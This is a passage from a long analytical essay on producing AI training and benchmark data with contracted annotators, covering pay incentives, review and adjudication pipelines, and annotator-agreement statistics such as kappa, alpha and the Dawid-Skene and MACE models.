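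Suppose a vendor pays $40 for a rubric that takes two hours to write properly, or 80 minutes if the contributor doesn't check the sources. Careful contributors earn $20 an hour, while careless ones earn $30. Sending faulty rubrics back is a weak deterrent if the repair takes the 40 minutes saved, because careless contributors would earn as much as careful ones even if reviewers caught every case. If the vendor instead refuses to pay for rejected rubrics, and reviewers never reject a sound one, careless work pays less than careful work once reviewers catch more than a third of cases. In practice reviewers make mistakes, so contributors need a way to appeal.

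Strict screening doesn't remove the incentive to rush when annotators are paid per item. Hao and colleagues paid people 8 yuan, a little over a dollar, for each model answer they graded to check the automated scoring. Even an annotator who had passed every test would have earned more per hour by reading faster.

Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing. But a vendor that has quoted the client a price based on an estimated time per item makes less profit when work is slow, so it may set a target time. One worker, Chris, saw people mention in Slack that they had exceeded the target on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. He started turning off the time tracker, Insightful, while he read the instructions. When he ran over the target, he stopped the clock and kept working for free, so he was in effect paid a fixed amount per task.

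Hidden work also makes time records inaccurate. If a task takes five hours and the contributor logs three and a half, a manager may conclude that the target is realistic and lower it again. A client that uses logged hours as evidence of careful work will be misled too.

A retail specialist who wrote requests designed to make a model fail told Dzieza that her target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they could not answer it. She then used another chatbot to make the text sound more human. Vendors forbid this, but the tighter limit gave her a new reason to do it.

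In the union's survey, more than half of the respondents who had an estimated time for their tasks felt it was often too short for accurate work. Workers prefer longer limits, so a client should not rely on their opinion alone. It can time careful people on the pilot batch and set a limit that nearly all of them can meet. If the task is to defeat a model, the limit may need to rise later because models improve. One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he struggled to finish one. Under a fixed quota, contributors like him may turn to trick questions or ambiguous wording.

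Paying reviewers per item encourages them to approve work, because returning an item takes longer. The reviewer has to identify the fault, cite the relevant rule and perhaps answer the contributor's objections. A bonus for each fault found encourages reviewers to return sound work over trivial faults. Hourly pay without a quota seems safer, provided that a senior reviewer checks a sample of both approved and returned items. These are inferences from the incentives, as neither Dzieza nor the union's survey measured how often hurried reviewers approve bad work.

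The way a vendor hands out tasks can also reward speed. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks about half an hour in advance, and contributors rushed to complete as many as possible before the supply ran out. Anyone who stopped to reread the guidelines got fewer tasks. Assigning each person a fixed share would end this competition for tasks.

Workers are often not paid while they wait for tasks. In the union's survey, 66 percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent received pay when no tasks were available. Respondents reported a median of 29 paid hours a week. Someone who worked those hours at $15 an hour and waited another eight without pay would earn less than $12 per hour at the computer.

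Training may be unpaid too. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker called John describes spending two hours preparing for a project that never started. AlgorithmWatch reports that many remote workers in Europe and the United States are not paid for training or meetings. If contributors have to read new instructions in their own time, some will skim them or keep following the old ones. A client that revises its guidelines should budget for the time contributors need to read them.

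Vendors may limit training and supervision for a legal reason. Three class-action lawsuits against Mercor, all filed in the six months before Dzieza's article, allege that the company exerts such "extraordinary control" over its contractors that it should treat them as employees. Required training and fixed meetings could strengthen that argument. The PLLuM project avoided the problem by employing its annotators, which also made it responsible for them when there was no work.

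### When projects stop and restart

The interruptions start with how developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch, and the vendor pauses the project while the developer finds out how the data affects the model. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, such as organic chemistry only. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor estimated, the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that developers withhold information from vendors, so vendors "inevitably" do the same to contributors.

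Vendors have reason to keep more people available than they need, because independent contractors cost nothing while they wait and a surplus ensures that somebody will take a task quickly. But when a project resumes after a pause, the client may get different people from the ones who learned the guidelines.

A Mercor project for Meta shows how badly a restart can go. About 5,000 people were tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November 2025, Mercor ended the project early, citing "scope changes", and invited them to a new one called Nova at $16 an hour. The work was the same, but Mercor had deleted the Slack support channels, and contributors could not find any team leaders. They did not know whether to repeat their assessments or where to begin. Any dispute about a borderline tag would have had to wait or go unresolved.

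The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states but would let people already on the project continue. Katya, who also received an invitation, saw the cut as an experiment in how little Mercor could pay without harming the data. No published comparison of tags from before and after the cut shows whether it did harm the data. Lower pay may have driven away people with better options, but tagging videos is simpler than writing a rubric, so the loss of skill may have mattered less than the loss of support.

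Other vendors also end work abruptly. Contributors to Surge's DataAnnotation site may learn that they have lost their jobs only when they log in and find no tasks. Fowler was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. The work screen, Slack channel and shared documents would disappear without a message, according to an extract published by Longreads (2026). Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and other companies gave similar replies.

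A sudden dismissal also leaves no chance to correct a misunderstanding. If contributors never learn whether they lost access because of an error, a slow week or a cancelled order, they cannot improve, and those who remain may become reluctant to admit that a task is taking too long or that a rule is unclear. The vendor loses the person best able to explain a doubtful item.

A client cannot always avoid pauses, since it may need to test one batch before ordering the next. It can pay a small group of senior reviewers to stay available between batches and to retrain and test everyone who joins or returns. It can also require the vendor to save the questions and rulings from the project's chat when it closes the chat. These measures may cost more than they save on a short project, but without them, a client that orders several batches would pay new people to learn the same rules each time.

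## Writing, reviewing and settling disputed items

Most projects take an item through the same stages. An author writes a draft, software checks it, a reviewer examines it and the author revises it. A second reviewer examines the new version, somebody settles any dispute, and the item goes into the delivery. The vendor's choices at each stage affect which faults remain.

Suppose a content creator submits this question for a finance benchmark: "A firm borrows £10,000 at 6 percent a year and repays everything after two years. How much interest does it owe?" The answer key is £1,271.60. The creator assumed that the bank adds interest every month but forgot to say so. Anyone who assumes it does so once a year will get £1,236.

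### The draft and the automatic check

Authors should submit a worked solution with the question and key. Here the solution would show interest of 0.5 percent a month, a figure that the question gives no reason to use. In *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), question authors planned the solution before they wrote the question. The benchmark tests AI agents that do research on the web, and each item starts as a graph of people, places and objects with facts that anyone can look up. In one item, a photograph of an iPhone leads to its titanium frame, then to two titanium aircraft, a flight museum and the Smithsonian Institution. A reviewer can check each link separately, though few people would need to ask such a question.

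For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work they had produced in their jobs into tasks. Each task has a request, any files it needs and a finished piece of work.

Software can then catch faults that take no expertise to recognize. *LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used automated agents on more than 17,000 items in Lao to find duplicates, inconsistent meanings and sensitive content, while experts checked facts, language and cultural fit. OpenAI's models screened GDPval drafts for missing files, work outside the stated occupation and tasks that looked like five minutes' work. A similar check might send back the loan question because it does not say how to round the answer.

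A vendor must also decide whether the software only advises or can block a draft. Its comments were advisory in GDPval, but it could block drafts in *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments, or levels, that an AI agent must pass in order. A review agent, which is a language model with tools and a set of criteria from the team, checks each draft for leaked answers, inauthentic files and rubric criteria that nobody could verify. It also attempts the whole task through the interface that tested agents will use. It gives one of five verdicts, from "strong accept" to "reject", and only drafts with at least an "accept" go to human reviewers.

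Giving the agent a veto saves reviewers from reading broken drafts. But if the agent raises a false objection, the author has to change a sound item to get it through, and authors may learn to write whatever the agent accepts. I expect this to affect unusual items most.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports early evidence on model reviewers from OpenAI, which trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took about fifty minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. But CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs than people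 did. Contractors who edited its comments caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 percent of cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Reviewers may also have deferred to a confidently worded critique.

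Models have improved greatly since then, but it is still unclear from newer evidence how well they check draft items. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions in five subjects and had experts mark the errors. On some of these collections, experts still did better than the top models of early 2025. In the Continual Learning Exam, a model that graded agents' work agreed with human labels on 97 percent of 732 rubric criteria. But those criteria already stated the right outcome, and a model that checks drafts has to notice when the stated outcome is wrong.

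*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a statistical method that flags questions where models' pattern of right and wrong answers does not fit the rest of the test. For instance, the answer key may be wrong if models with high total scores miss a question that weaker models get right. On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84 percent of the flagged questions.

Some clients keep only questions that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, and this raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and a model correctly answers 80 percent of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5 percent of the drafts to about 21 percent of the questions kept.

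### Solving the item or checking the answer

The first reviewer can either solve the item before seeing the key or read the key and judge whether it is right. A reviewer who reads the worked solution to the loan question first sees interest added monthly 24 times, finds the arithmetic correct and may well approve the item. A reviewer who solves the item first gets £1,236 and discovers that the question is missing a condition.

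GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of graduate-level science questions, tested its questions by having people answer them. An expert in the field attempted each multiple-choice question and commented on it, the question's writer revised it, and a second expert attempted the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried it with full access to the web. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, quotes results showing that experts chose the keyed answer 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent after allowing for their own clear mistakes, while non-experts chose it 34 percent of the time.

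About 35 of every 100 expert attempts did not match the answer key, and only about nine of those were clear mistakes by the expert. The other 26 could be due to a wrong key, an ambiguous question or an expert who still had not recognized a mistake. Telling these apart takes further work, which is the main drawback of blind solving on hard material.

The non-experts tested whether a web search would reveal the answer. They scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it seems that searching usually didn't reveal it. Their low scores are not evidence that the answer key is right, because they would also score low if the key were wrong.

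An expert who agrees with the answer key may also have guessed or used faulty reasoning. Asking reviewers to write down their reasoning and comparing it with the author's would expose some of these cases.

Having reviewers solve every task is impractical when the tasks are long. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average, so solving all 1,320 once would take more than 9,000 hours. GDPval's reviewers instead judged whether another professional in the same occupation could complete the task with the material provided. A vendor with long tasks could have people solve a random sample, or have a model attempt every task, as the Continual Learning Exam does.

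A rubric has no single answer to work out, but reviewers can list the criteria they expect before reading the author's list, which makes omissions easier to notice. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a model instead drafts the rubric, physicians point out missing criteria and wrong weights, and another model revises it until the physicians approve. This saves physicians' time, but a plausible draft may discourage them from looking for what it omits. In the CriticGPT study, contractors who received a ready-made critique often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, though this could also mean there was little left to add.

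### Correcting, returning or rejecting

The reviewer of the loan question could fix it in a minute by adding "compounded yearly" and changing the key to £1,236. The question would then be valid but easier than the author intended. The author would also learn nothing from the fix and might leave out the same condition next time.

A reviewer who rewrites an item becomes one of its authors, and people tend to judge their own work favorably. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. Someone else should therefore approve any substantial correction. *DR. BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 214 research report-writing tasks for AI agents, lets reviewers refine criteria and rewrite questions, then requires two more rounds of manual review.

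Returning a disputed item to its author keeps the writer's and reviewer's roles separate and lets the author explain the question's purpose. In GDPval, reviewers gave detailed comments and the author revised the item before each further review. This process is slow, though, and requires the author to still be on the project, which may not be the case because some vendors dismiss workers suddenly.

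A reviewer who can only reject items needs the least time and has no stake in a repaired version. This suits cheap items that authors can easily replace. Rejecting difficult items instead of repairing them wastes work, and it may make the benchmark easier, because first drafts of complicated questions are more likely to contain errors and be rejected.

A sensible compromise is for reviewers to fix spelling and formatting themselves, return an item to its author if a problem affects the answer, and reject it after two or three failed revisions. Under this rule, the loan question goes back to its author, who adds "compounded monthly" and leaves the answer key unchanged.

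### A second review and shared blind spots

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are faulty, and a reviewer catches 70 percent of the faulty drafts without rejecting any good ones. The reviewer removes 140 drafts, which leaves 60 faulty drafts among 860, or 7.0 percent. A second, independent reviewer who is equally good removes 42 more, leaving 18 among 818, or 2.2 percent. But if the second reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the first and catches only 30 percent of the remaining faulty drafts, 42 remain among 842, or 5.0 percent.

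The second reviewer also has to read more items to find each fault. The first reviewer reads about 7 items per fault, and an independent second reviewer reads about 20. If the two reviewers share blind spots, the second reads about 48.

Shared blind spots are difficult to detect because they make reviewers look more reliable. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 200 faults, and two reviewers each read all the drafts separately and find 140. If they miss faults independently, about 98 of the faults they find will be the same. The vendor doesn't know the total, but can see that the second reviewer found 70 percent of the first one's faults. It estimates that 140 is about 70 percent of the total, which gives a total of about 200. Together the reviewers found 182, so the vendor correctly concludes that about 18 remain.

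With the shared blind spots from the example, the reviewers' lists have 122 faults in common, and the same calculation estimates about 161 faults in total. Together the reviewers have found 158, so the vendor concludes that about three remain, when 42 actually do.

Reviewers may share blind spots because they trained together, follow the same flawed guidelines or consult the same AI model. GDPval drew most of its reviewers from the people who wrote its tasks. Researchers first read every task, then trained and promoted the writers whose tasks were consistently good. The best of these became lead reviewers and promoted others. These reviewers know the work well, but they may accept the shortcuts they took when writing tasks, and leads may favor people who think as they do. The research team guarded against this by regularly checking tasks that reviewers had approved.

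The Continual Learning Exam assigns two human reviewers at random, and each does a full review independently. This stops authors from choosing friendly reviewers, but it can't help if everyone in the pool makes the same assumption. A vendor can reduce that risk by recruiting the second reviewer from a different employer or specialty, hiding the first verdict from that reviewer, and giving the two reviewers different jobs, such as solving the question and checking its sources.

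For the loan question, a second reviewer from the author's own bank would probably read "6 percent a year, compounded monthly" as 0.5 percent a month and approve it. A reviewer with a different background takes 6 percent to be the effective yearly rate, which already includes the monthly compounding, so they get £1,236 and object.

### Settling the dispute

When two reviewers disagree about an item, the vendor's default rule affects how many faulty items remain. In the example with independent reviewers, if the vendor discards every item that either reviewer objects to, 2.2 percent of the remaining items are faulty. If the vendor discards an item only when both object, it removes 98 of the 200 faulty drafts. The other 102 are then among 902 remaining items, or 11.3 percent, which is worse than with a single review.

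Real reviewers also object to good items. If each of two reviewers wrongly objects to 5 percent of the 800 sound drafts, requiring both to accept holds up 78 of them. The Continual Learning Exam requires both to accept but returns the held-up items to their authors, so wrong objections delay good tasks rather than eliminate them.

The strictness is justified because an agent passes a level only if it meets every criterion, and levels have 27 criteria on average. If each criterion had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a level with 27 would have about a 24 percent chance of containing at least one bad one. An agent that did everything right could then fail the level and lose all the later levels of that task.

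Projects that cannot return every disputed item need another way to settle them. A majority vote is quick, and it works well if reviewers' mistakes are independent. Three reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time will then produce a correct majority about 90 percent of the time. Voting works badly if one reviewer knows something the others do not, as when two general practitioners outvote a pharmacist on a drug interaction.

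One variant also asks people to predict how others will answer. It picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular. If 35 percent answer "no" but the group expected only 25 percent, "no" wins. The method relies on the fact that people who know something uncommon often know that it is uncommon. It needs many respondents, and few vendors can find, say, twenty actuaries for one question.

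In a discussion, the pharmacist can explain the interaction and change the others' minds. But people can also give way to whoever is most senior or stubborn, so the vendor should record each person's verdict before they talk. When Zhao and colleagues prepared the human labels for testing their grading model, the annotators labeled each criterion independently and then resolved their disagreements.

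An expert's ruling takes less time than a discussion and makes one person accountable for the decision, but the expert's own blind spots can then affect the data. Requiring a written reason helps because other people can challenge it. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, OpenAI used the most severe of three verdicts instead of an expert's ruling, which is practical only if the project has more items than it needs.

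To test how far physicians agree, OpenAI had them judge whether models' answers met certain rubric criteria in HealthBench, its benchmark of medical conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

Little of this disagreement came from individual physicians being harsh or lenient. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A vendor would therefore have reduced disagreement very little by dismissing its strictest reviewers.

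The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when there was no uncertainty, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This suggests that an adjudicator should check whether the item leaves something out before deciding who is right, and send it back if it does. This check would not prevent most disputes, since missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

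Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Predictions based on features such as the length and wording of the text were only slightly better than chance, so a vendor probably can't save money by reserving second reviews for items that look contentious.

On the loan question, the author and both reviewers might vote two to one for the key and leave the wording unchanged. A finance expert would more likely rule that the key follows the usual convention but that the objection is reasonable. The author would then change the rate to "a nominal rate of 6 percent a year, compounded monthly", which makes £1,271.60 the only correct answer.

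### Release

Late edits can introduce new faults. If an editor changes "two years" to "three years" to avoid a near-duplicate, the key is wrong again, and the reviewers have approved only the old wording. The vendor should rerun the automatic check on the final text and have someone solve any item whose wording or key changed after its last review. It should then lock the item and keep the earlier versions, the reviewers' independent answers and the ruling.

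### Four designs compared

Models' first scores on GPQA, HealthBench and GDPval are out of date, but it is still useful to compare how those benchmarks were built with how the newer Continual Learning Exam was built.

| Benchmark | What authors wrote | How others checked it | What the checks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions | Two experts and three skilled non-experts attempted each question | Experts matched the key 65% of the time, non-experts 34% |
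| HealthBench | Rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations | Physicians judged answers against 34 shared criteria | Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases |
| GDPval | 1,320 professional tasks | At least three human reviews per task, five on average | Graders rated 89% of tasks well specified |
| Continual Learning Exam | 120 tasks with five levels each | A review agent, then two random reviewers who both had to accept | No published count of returned drafts |

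These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Even GPQA's Diamond subset, its most selective version, probably contains some mistakes, because an expert can choose the answer marked correct while understanding the question differently from its writer. The question writers and experts would have to discuss each question to find out how often this happened.

HealthBench's agreement test covers only a small part of its rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a rival Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The test used 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so it provides little evidence about criteria written for a single conversation. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians chose and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to medical evidence.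 It proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines. This would make each criterion easier to trace, but patients often ask about things that guidelines do not cover.

In GDPval, the professionals who graded the finished work rated about 8 percent of tasks as underspecified, even after repeated review. Some of these tasks may be realistic, since real requests are often vague. Even when review makes a task clear, people can still disagree about what a good result looks like. When GDPval's graders compared pieces of work, two graders agreed about 71 percent of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie.

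The Continual Learning Exam has the strictest entry rule of the four, but it does not report how many drafts were returned, so readers cannot tell whether the review agent or the human reviewers caught more faults. A vendor that copies the design should record from the start how many drafts each stage returns, because one of the stages may add very little.

GPQA's blind solving seems the best choice for short questions with a definite answer, since it tests the answer key directly. Long professional tasks need something closer to GDPval's repeated reviews, preferably with a trial run by a model. A project that produces rubrics should test agreement on a sample of item-specific criteria as well as on the general ones. If a single bad criterion can fail a whole task, both reviewers should have to accept each criterion.

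The published figures don't include results for a cheaper procedure on the same drafts. A client can make this comparison during the pilot by giving the same 100 drafts to two reviewers, one who solves them and one who reads the key first. A specialist from outside the vendor's pool would then examine every item either reviewer flagged and a random sample of those both approved.

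## Measuring quality with agreement, known answers and samples

Reviewers improve individual items, but the client still has to decide whether a delivery of thousands of items is good enough to use, usually without reading most of them. It can measure how often annotators agree, test them on items with known answers, and inspect a random sample. Poor data can pass any of these checks if the client misreads the result.

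### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it tends to be high when one label is much more common than the others. If two people each mark a random 5 percent of comments as abusive without reading them, they will agree on about 90.5 percent of the comments.

Cohen's kappa, the score in the D2VBench entry test, corrects the observed agreement *p* for chance with the formula (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The chance agreement, *c*, is the product of the two annotators' rates of using a label, summed over all labels. For the unread comments, *c* is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905, the same as *p*, so kappa is 0.

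The correction for chance agreement is severe when one label is rare. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (Khan and Farea, 2026) reports that a human author and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed 251 candidate questions for a benchmark about business software. The human rejected one question. Claude rejected the same one and one more, so they agreed on 250 of 251, or 99.6 percent. By chance, both would keep a question with probability 250/251 × 249/251 and both would reject it with probability 1/251 × 2/251, so expected agreement is 98.8 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.99602 − 0.98811) / (1 − 0.98811), or 0.665.

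That is a modest score for two annotators who disagreed once, and it depends almost entirely on two rejected questions. If the human had rejected a question that Claude kept, instead of the one they both rejected, agreement would still be 98.8 percent but kappa would be slightly below zero. The annotators could also revise questions. The human revised 156 and Claude revised 149, so a kappa for the decision to revise would have been more informative because it would rest on far more cases.

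For the questions that both kept, the human and Claude agreed on all 415 labels, a kappa of 1.000. But both could see machine-suggested labels for each question, so, as Khan and Farea acknowledge, the score measures agreement on corrections and not independent judgment. Two annotators who accepted every suggestion without reading it would also have scored 1.000. A project that uses suggested labels can hide them on a random subset of items and measure agreement on that subset.

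Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two annotators, with annotators who each labeled only part of the data, and with labels that can differ by degree, such as ratings. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average distance between two labels for the same item and *D*ₑ is the average distance between labels for different items, which represents the disagreement expected by chance. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For ratings from 1 to 5, it can be the squared difference, so that a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. If *D*ₒ is 0.8 and *D*ₑ is 2, alpha is 0.6. Weighted kappa also weights disagreements by distance, but for two annotators.

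| Kind of label | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Categories, two annotators | Percentage agreement with Cohen's kappa |
| Ratings on a scale, two annotators | Weighted kappa |
| Several annotators, or gaps in the data | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Passages marked in a text | F1 between pairs of annotators |
| Several labels per item | Alpha with partial credit for overlap |

For *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had students mark the features that British car advertisements mention, such as heated seats. Kappa does not suit this task because it requires a count of the passages that both annotators left unmarked, and a text has no definite number of those. The students' F1, which does not require that count, was 84.7 percent on 514 advertisements.

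Annotators then linked each marked phrase to one or more entries in the manufacturer's list of features. Two annotators chose exactly the same entries in 52.5 percent of 118 comparisons. A score that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.69, kappa was 0.64 and alpha was 0.56. All four figures describe the same labels, so a contract should name the measure in advance to keep the vendor from reporting whichever looks best.

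### Why agreement is not accuracy

A client that compares pairs of annotators on agreement alone can choose the wrong pair. Suppose two annotators each label 90 percent of yes-or-no items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82 percent of the items, and 98.8 percent of the labels they agree on are right. Another two annotators misread the guidelines in the same way and so mislabel the same 10 percent of items, but make no other mistakes. They agree on every item, but only 90 percent of their labels are right.

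*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) describes a common two-step safeguard. The project first checks whether annotators agree, which shows whether the task is clear to them. Someone who knows what the client wanted then checks a sample of the labels the annotators agreed on. The second step is easy to skip because those items look finished.

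Low agreement is still a useful warning, though it can't show which annotator is wrong.

### Known-answer items

A known-answer item has a label that experts have already decided. The vendor mixes these items into the ordinary work and compares each annotator's labels with the experts' labels. Unlike measuring agreement, this can expose a mistake that every annotator makes, unless the experts make it too.

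Measuring one annotator's accuracy precisely takes many known-answer items. An annotator who gets 18 of 20 right has an observed accuracy of 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 68 to 99 percent. If one item in ten has a known answer, the annotator has to label 200 items to provide even that much evidence. The method is therefore better at finding people who have badly misunderstood the task than at ranking good annotators. Experts also tend to choose clear cases as known-answer items, so accuracy on these items probably overstates accuracy on the rest.

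The choice of check items matters as much as their number. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 14 languages judged whether answers about public issues expressed appropriate values. Each set of 50 answers included 10 that three language models had all judged inappropriate. The annotators for a language passed if they also judged more than 95 percent of these inappropriate.

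Someone who called every answer inappropriate would have passed with a perfect score. In a later check with the same bias, five models re-examined only the answers that annotators had called appropriate, and an answer was sent back if at least four models judged it inappropriate. A third native speaker, however, settled disagreements in both directions. The team could have tested for excessive strictness with little extra work, because it had also selected 10 answers per set that all three models judged appropriate.

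An answer can still be open to dispute when three models agree on it, particularly on questions where cultures differ. An annotator who had good reason to disagree with the models would have lost marks for it. If several otherwise reliable annotators miss the same known-answer item, the quality lead should recheck the answer before retraining them.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

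Statistical models can estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. One widely used model, from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), was developed for medical records, where the true answer may be unavailable.

For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same large set of yes-or-no items. Ana agrees with each of the others on 58 percent of the items, while Ben and Chloe agree with each other on 52 percent. This suggests that Ana is the most accurate.

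Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and their mistakes are independent, the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). That difference is 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Chloe, and 0.04 for Ben and Chloe. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2*a* − 1 for Ana. If she does better than guessing, 2*a* − 1 is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90 percent. The same method gives 60 percent for both Ben and Chloe.

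These accuracy estimates can overturn a majority vote. Suppose Ana, who is right 90 percent of the time, answers "yes" to an item, while Ben and Chloe, who are each right 60 percent of the time, answer "no". If both answers are equally common overall, the odds in favor of "yes" are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

Dawid and Skene's method handles more than two labels and estimates a separate error rate for each annotator and each kind of mistake. It starts with rough estimates of the correct labels, uses them to estimate the error rates, then uses those rates to improve the labels, repeating until the estimates stop changing. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model for crowd workers, some of whom pick labels carelessly to earn more. MACE assumes that an annotator either gives the correct label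 or picks one without regard to the item. An annotator's competence score is the estimated share of their labels not picked this way.

These methods can give badly wrong estimates when annotators' mistakes are not independent. If Chloe copies all of Ben's labels, the two agree on everything, and the calculation above puts their accuracy at 100 percent and Ana's at 58 percent. Annotators who share a misunderstanding distort the estimates in the same way, but less severely.

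In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used MACE to filter labels from about 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers read tweets from 2020 and judged whether the author would stay in the tagged city for up to a day, up to 30 days or longer. In each batch, the team dropped the worker with the lowest competence score and recalculated alpha, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average alpha was 0.68, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right because the team kept removing workers until alpha was high enough.

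The team also had six language models label the tweets, dropped the two that agreed least with the others, and combined the remaining four with MACE. The filtered human labels and the combined model labels matched on about 36 percent of tweets. Chance alone would produce about 46 percent agreement, given how often each label appeared in each set, so kappa is roughly −0.17. On half of the tweets, one label was that the author would leave within a day and the other was that the author would stay more than 30 days.

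Yu and colleagues traced these conflicts to several causes. Sometimes the annotator or model estimated the time spent at the venue mentioned in the tweet instead of in the city, which suggests that the instructions needed a worked example. The team discarded tweets that remained ambiguous. It had deliberately recruited annotators of different ages and education because they interpret such stays differently. Removing the annotators who disagree most can undo that variety.

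Annotators can also be screened by comparing their answers with a language model's. Ventirozos and colleagues had a Gemini model repeat all 5,440 linking decisions and compared its choices with those of 44 annotator identities. Their preregistered rule flagged an identity only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators. The rule flagged nobody because few items had labels from two people.

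The team removed two identities anyway because they agreed poorly with the model. One was a pilot session with a kappa of 0.03 on six records, and the other was an annotator with a kappa of 0.23 on 24. The researchers also read all 30 records and found that both had misread the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel, for example. The team replaced the records with the model's own labels, and agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. Removing the records that differ most from a reference will nearly always raise agreement, so the manual review is much better evidence that the removals were right than either this increase or kappas from such small samples.

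### How HelpSteer2 filtered its ratings

NVIDIA has published unusually full details of how it filtered a vendor's ratings. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators from Scale AI rated answers to chatbot prompts from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three ratings closest to one another.

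Scale AI gave every rating at least two human reviews and removed the ratings of annotators who often disagreed with others. NVIDIA then dropped about 10 percent of the samples because their remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Together, the companies excluded about half of all ratings.

Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after Scale AI's checks and 0.791 after the last step. Some of the first increase probably came from better work, because the team also clarified borderline cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But keeping the three closest ratings raises agreement even if nobody's work improves. If five people label an item "yes" or "no" by flipping a coin, at least three labels always match, so keeping three matching labels would produce perfect agreement from random answers. The effect is weaker with a five-point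 scale and when most answers get only three ratings, but readers can't separate it from real improvement using the published figures.

The filter can also change the score. Suppose the five helpfulness ratings for an answer are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4, which average 1.8. The filter keeps the three closest ratings, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33, so an answer that divided the annotators is recorded as one they all found nearly useless.

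Coherence had a kappa of only 0.428 even after filtering, but annotators may still have rated it carefully. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. When almost every answer deserves a similar score, the agreement expected by chance is high, which lowers kappa, as it did for the business-software questions.

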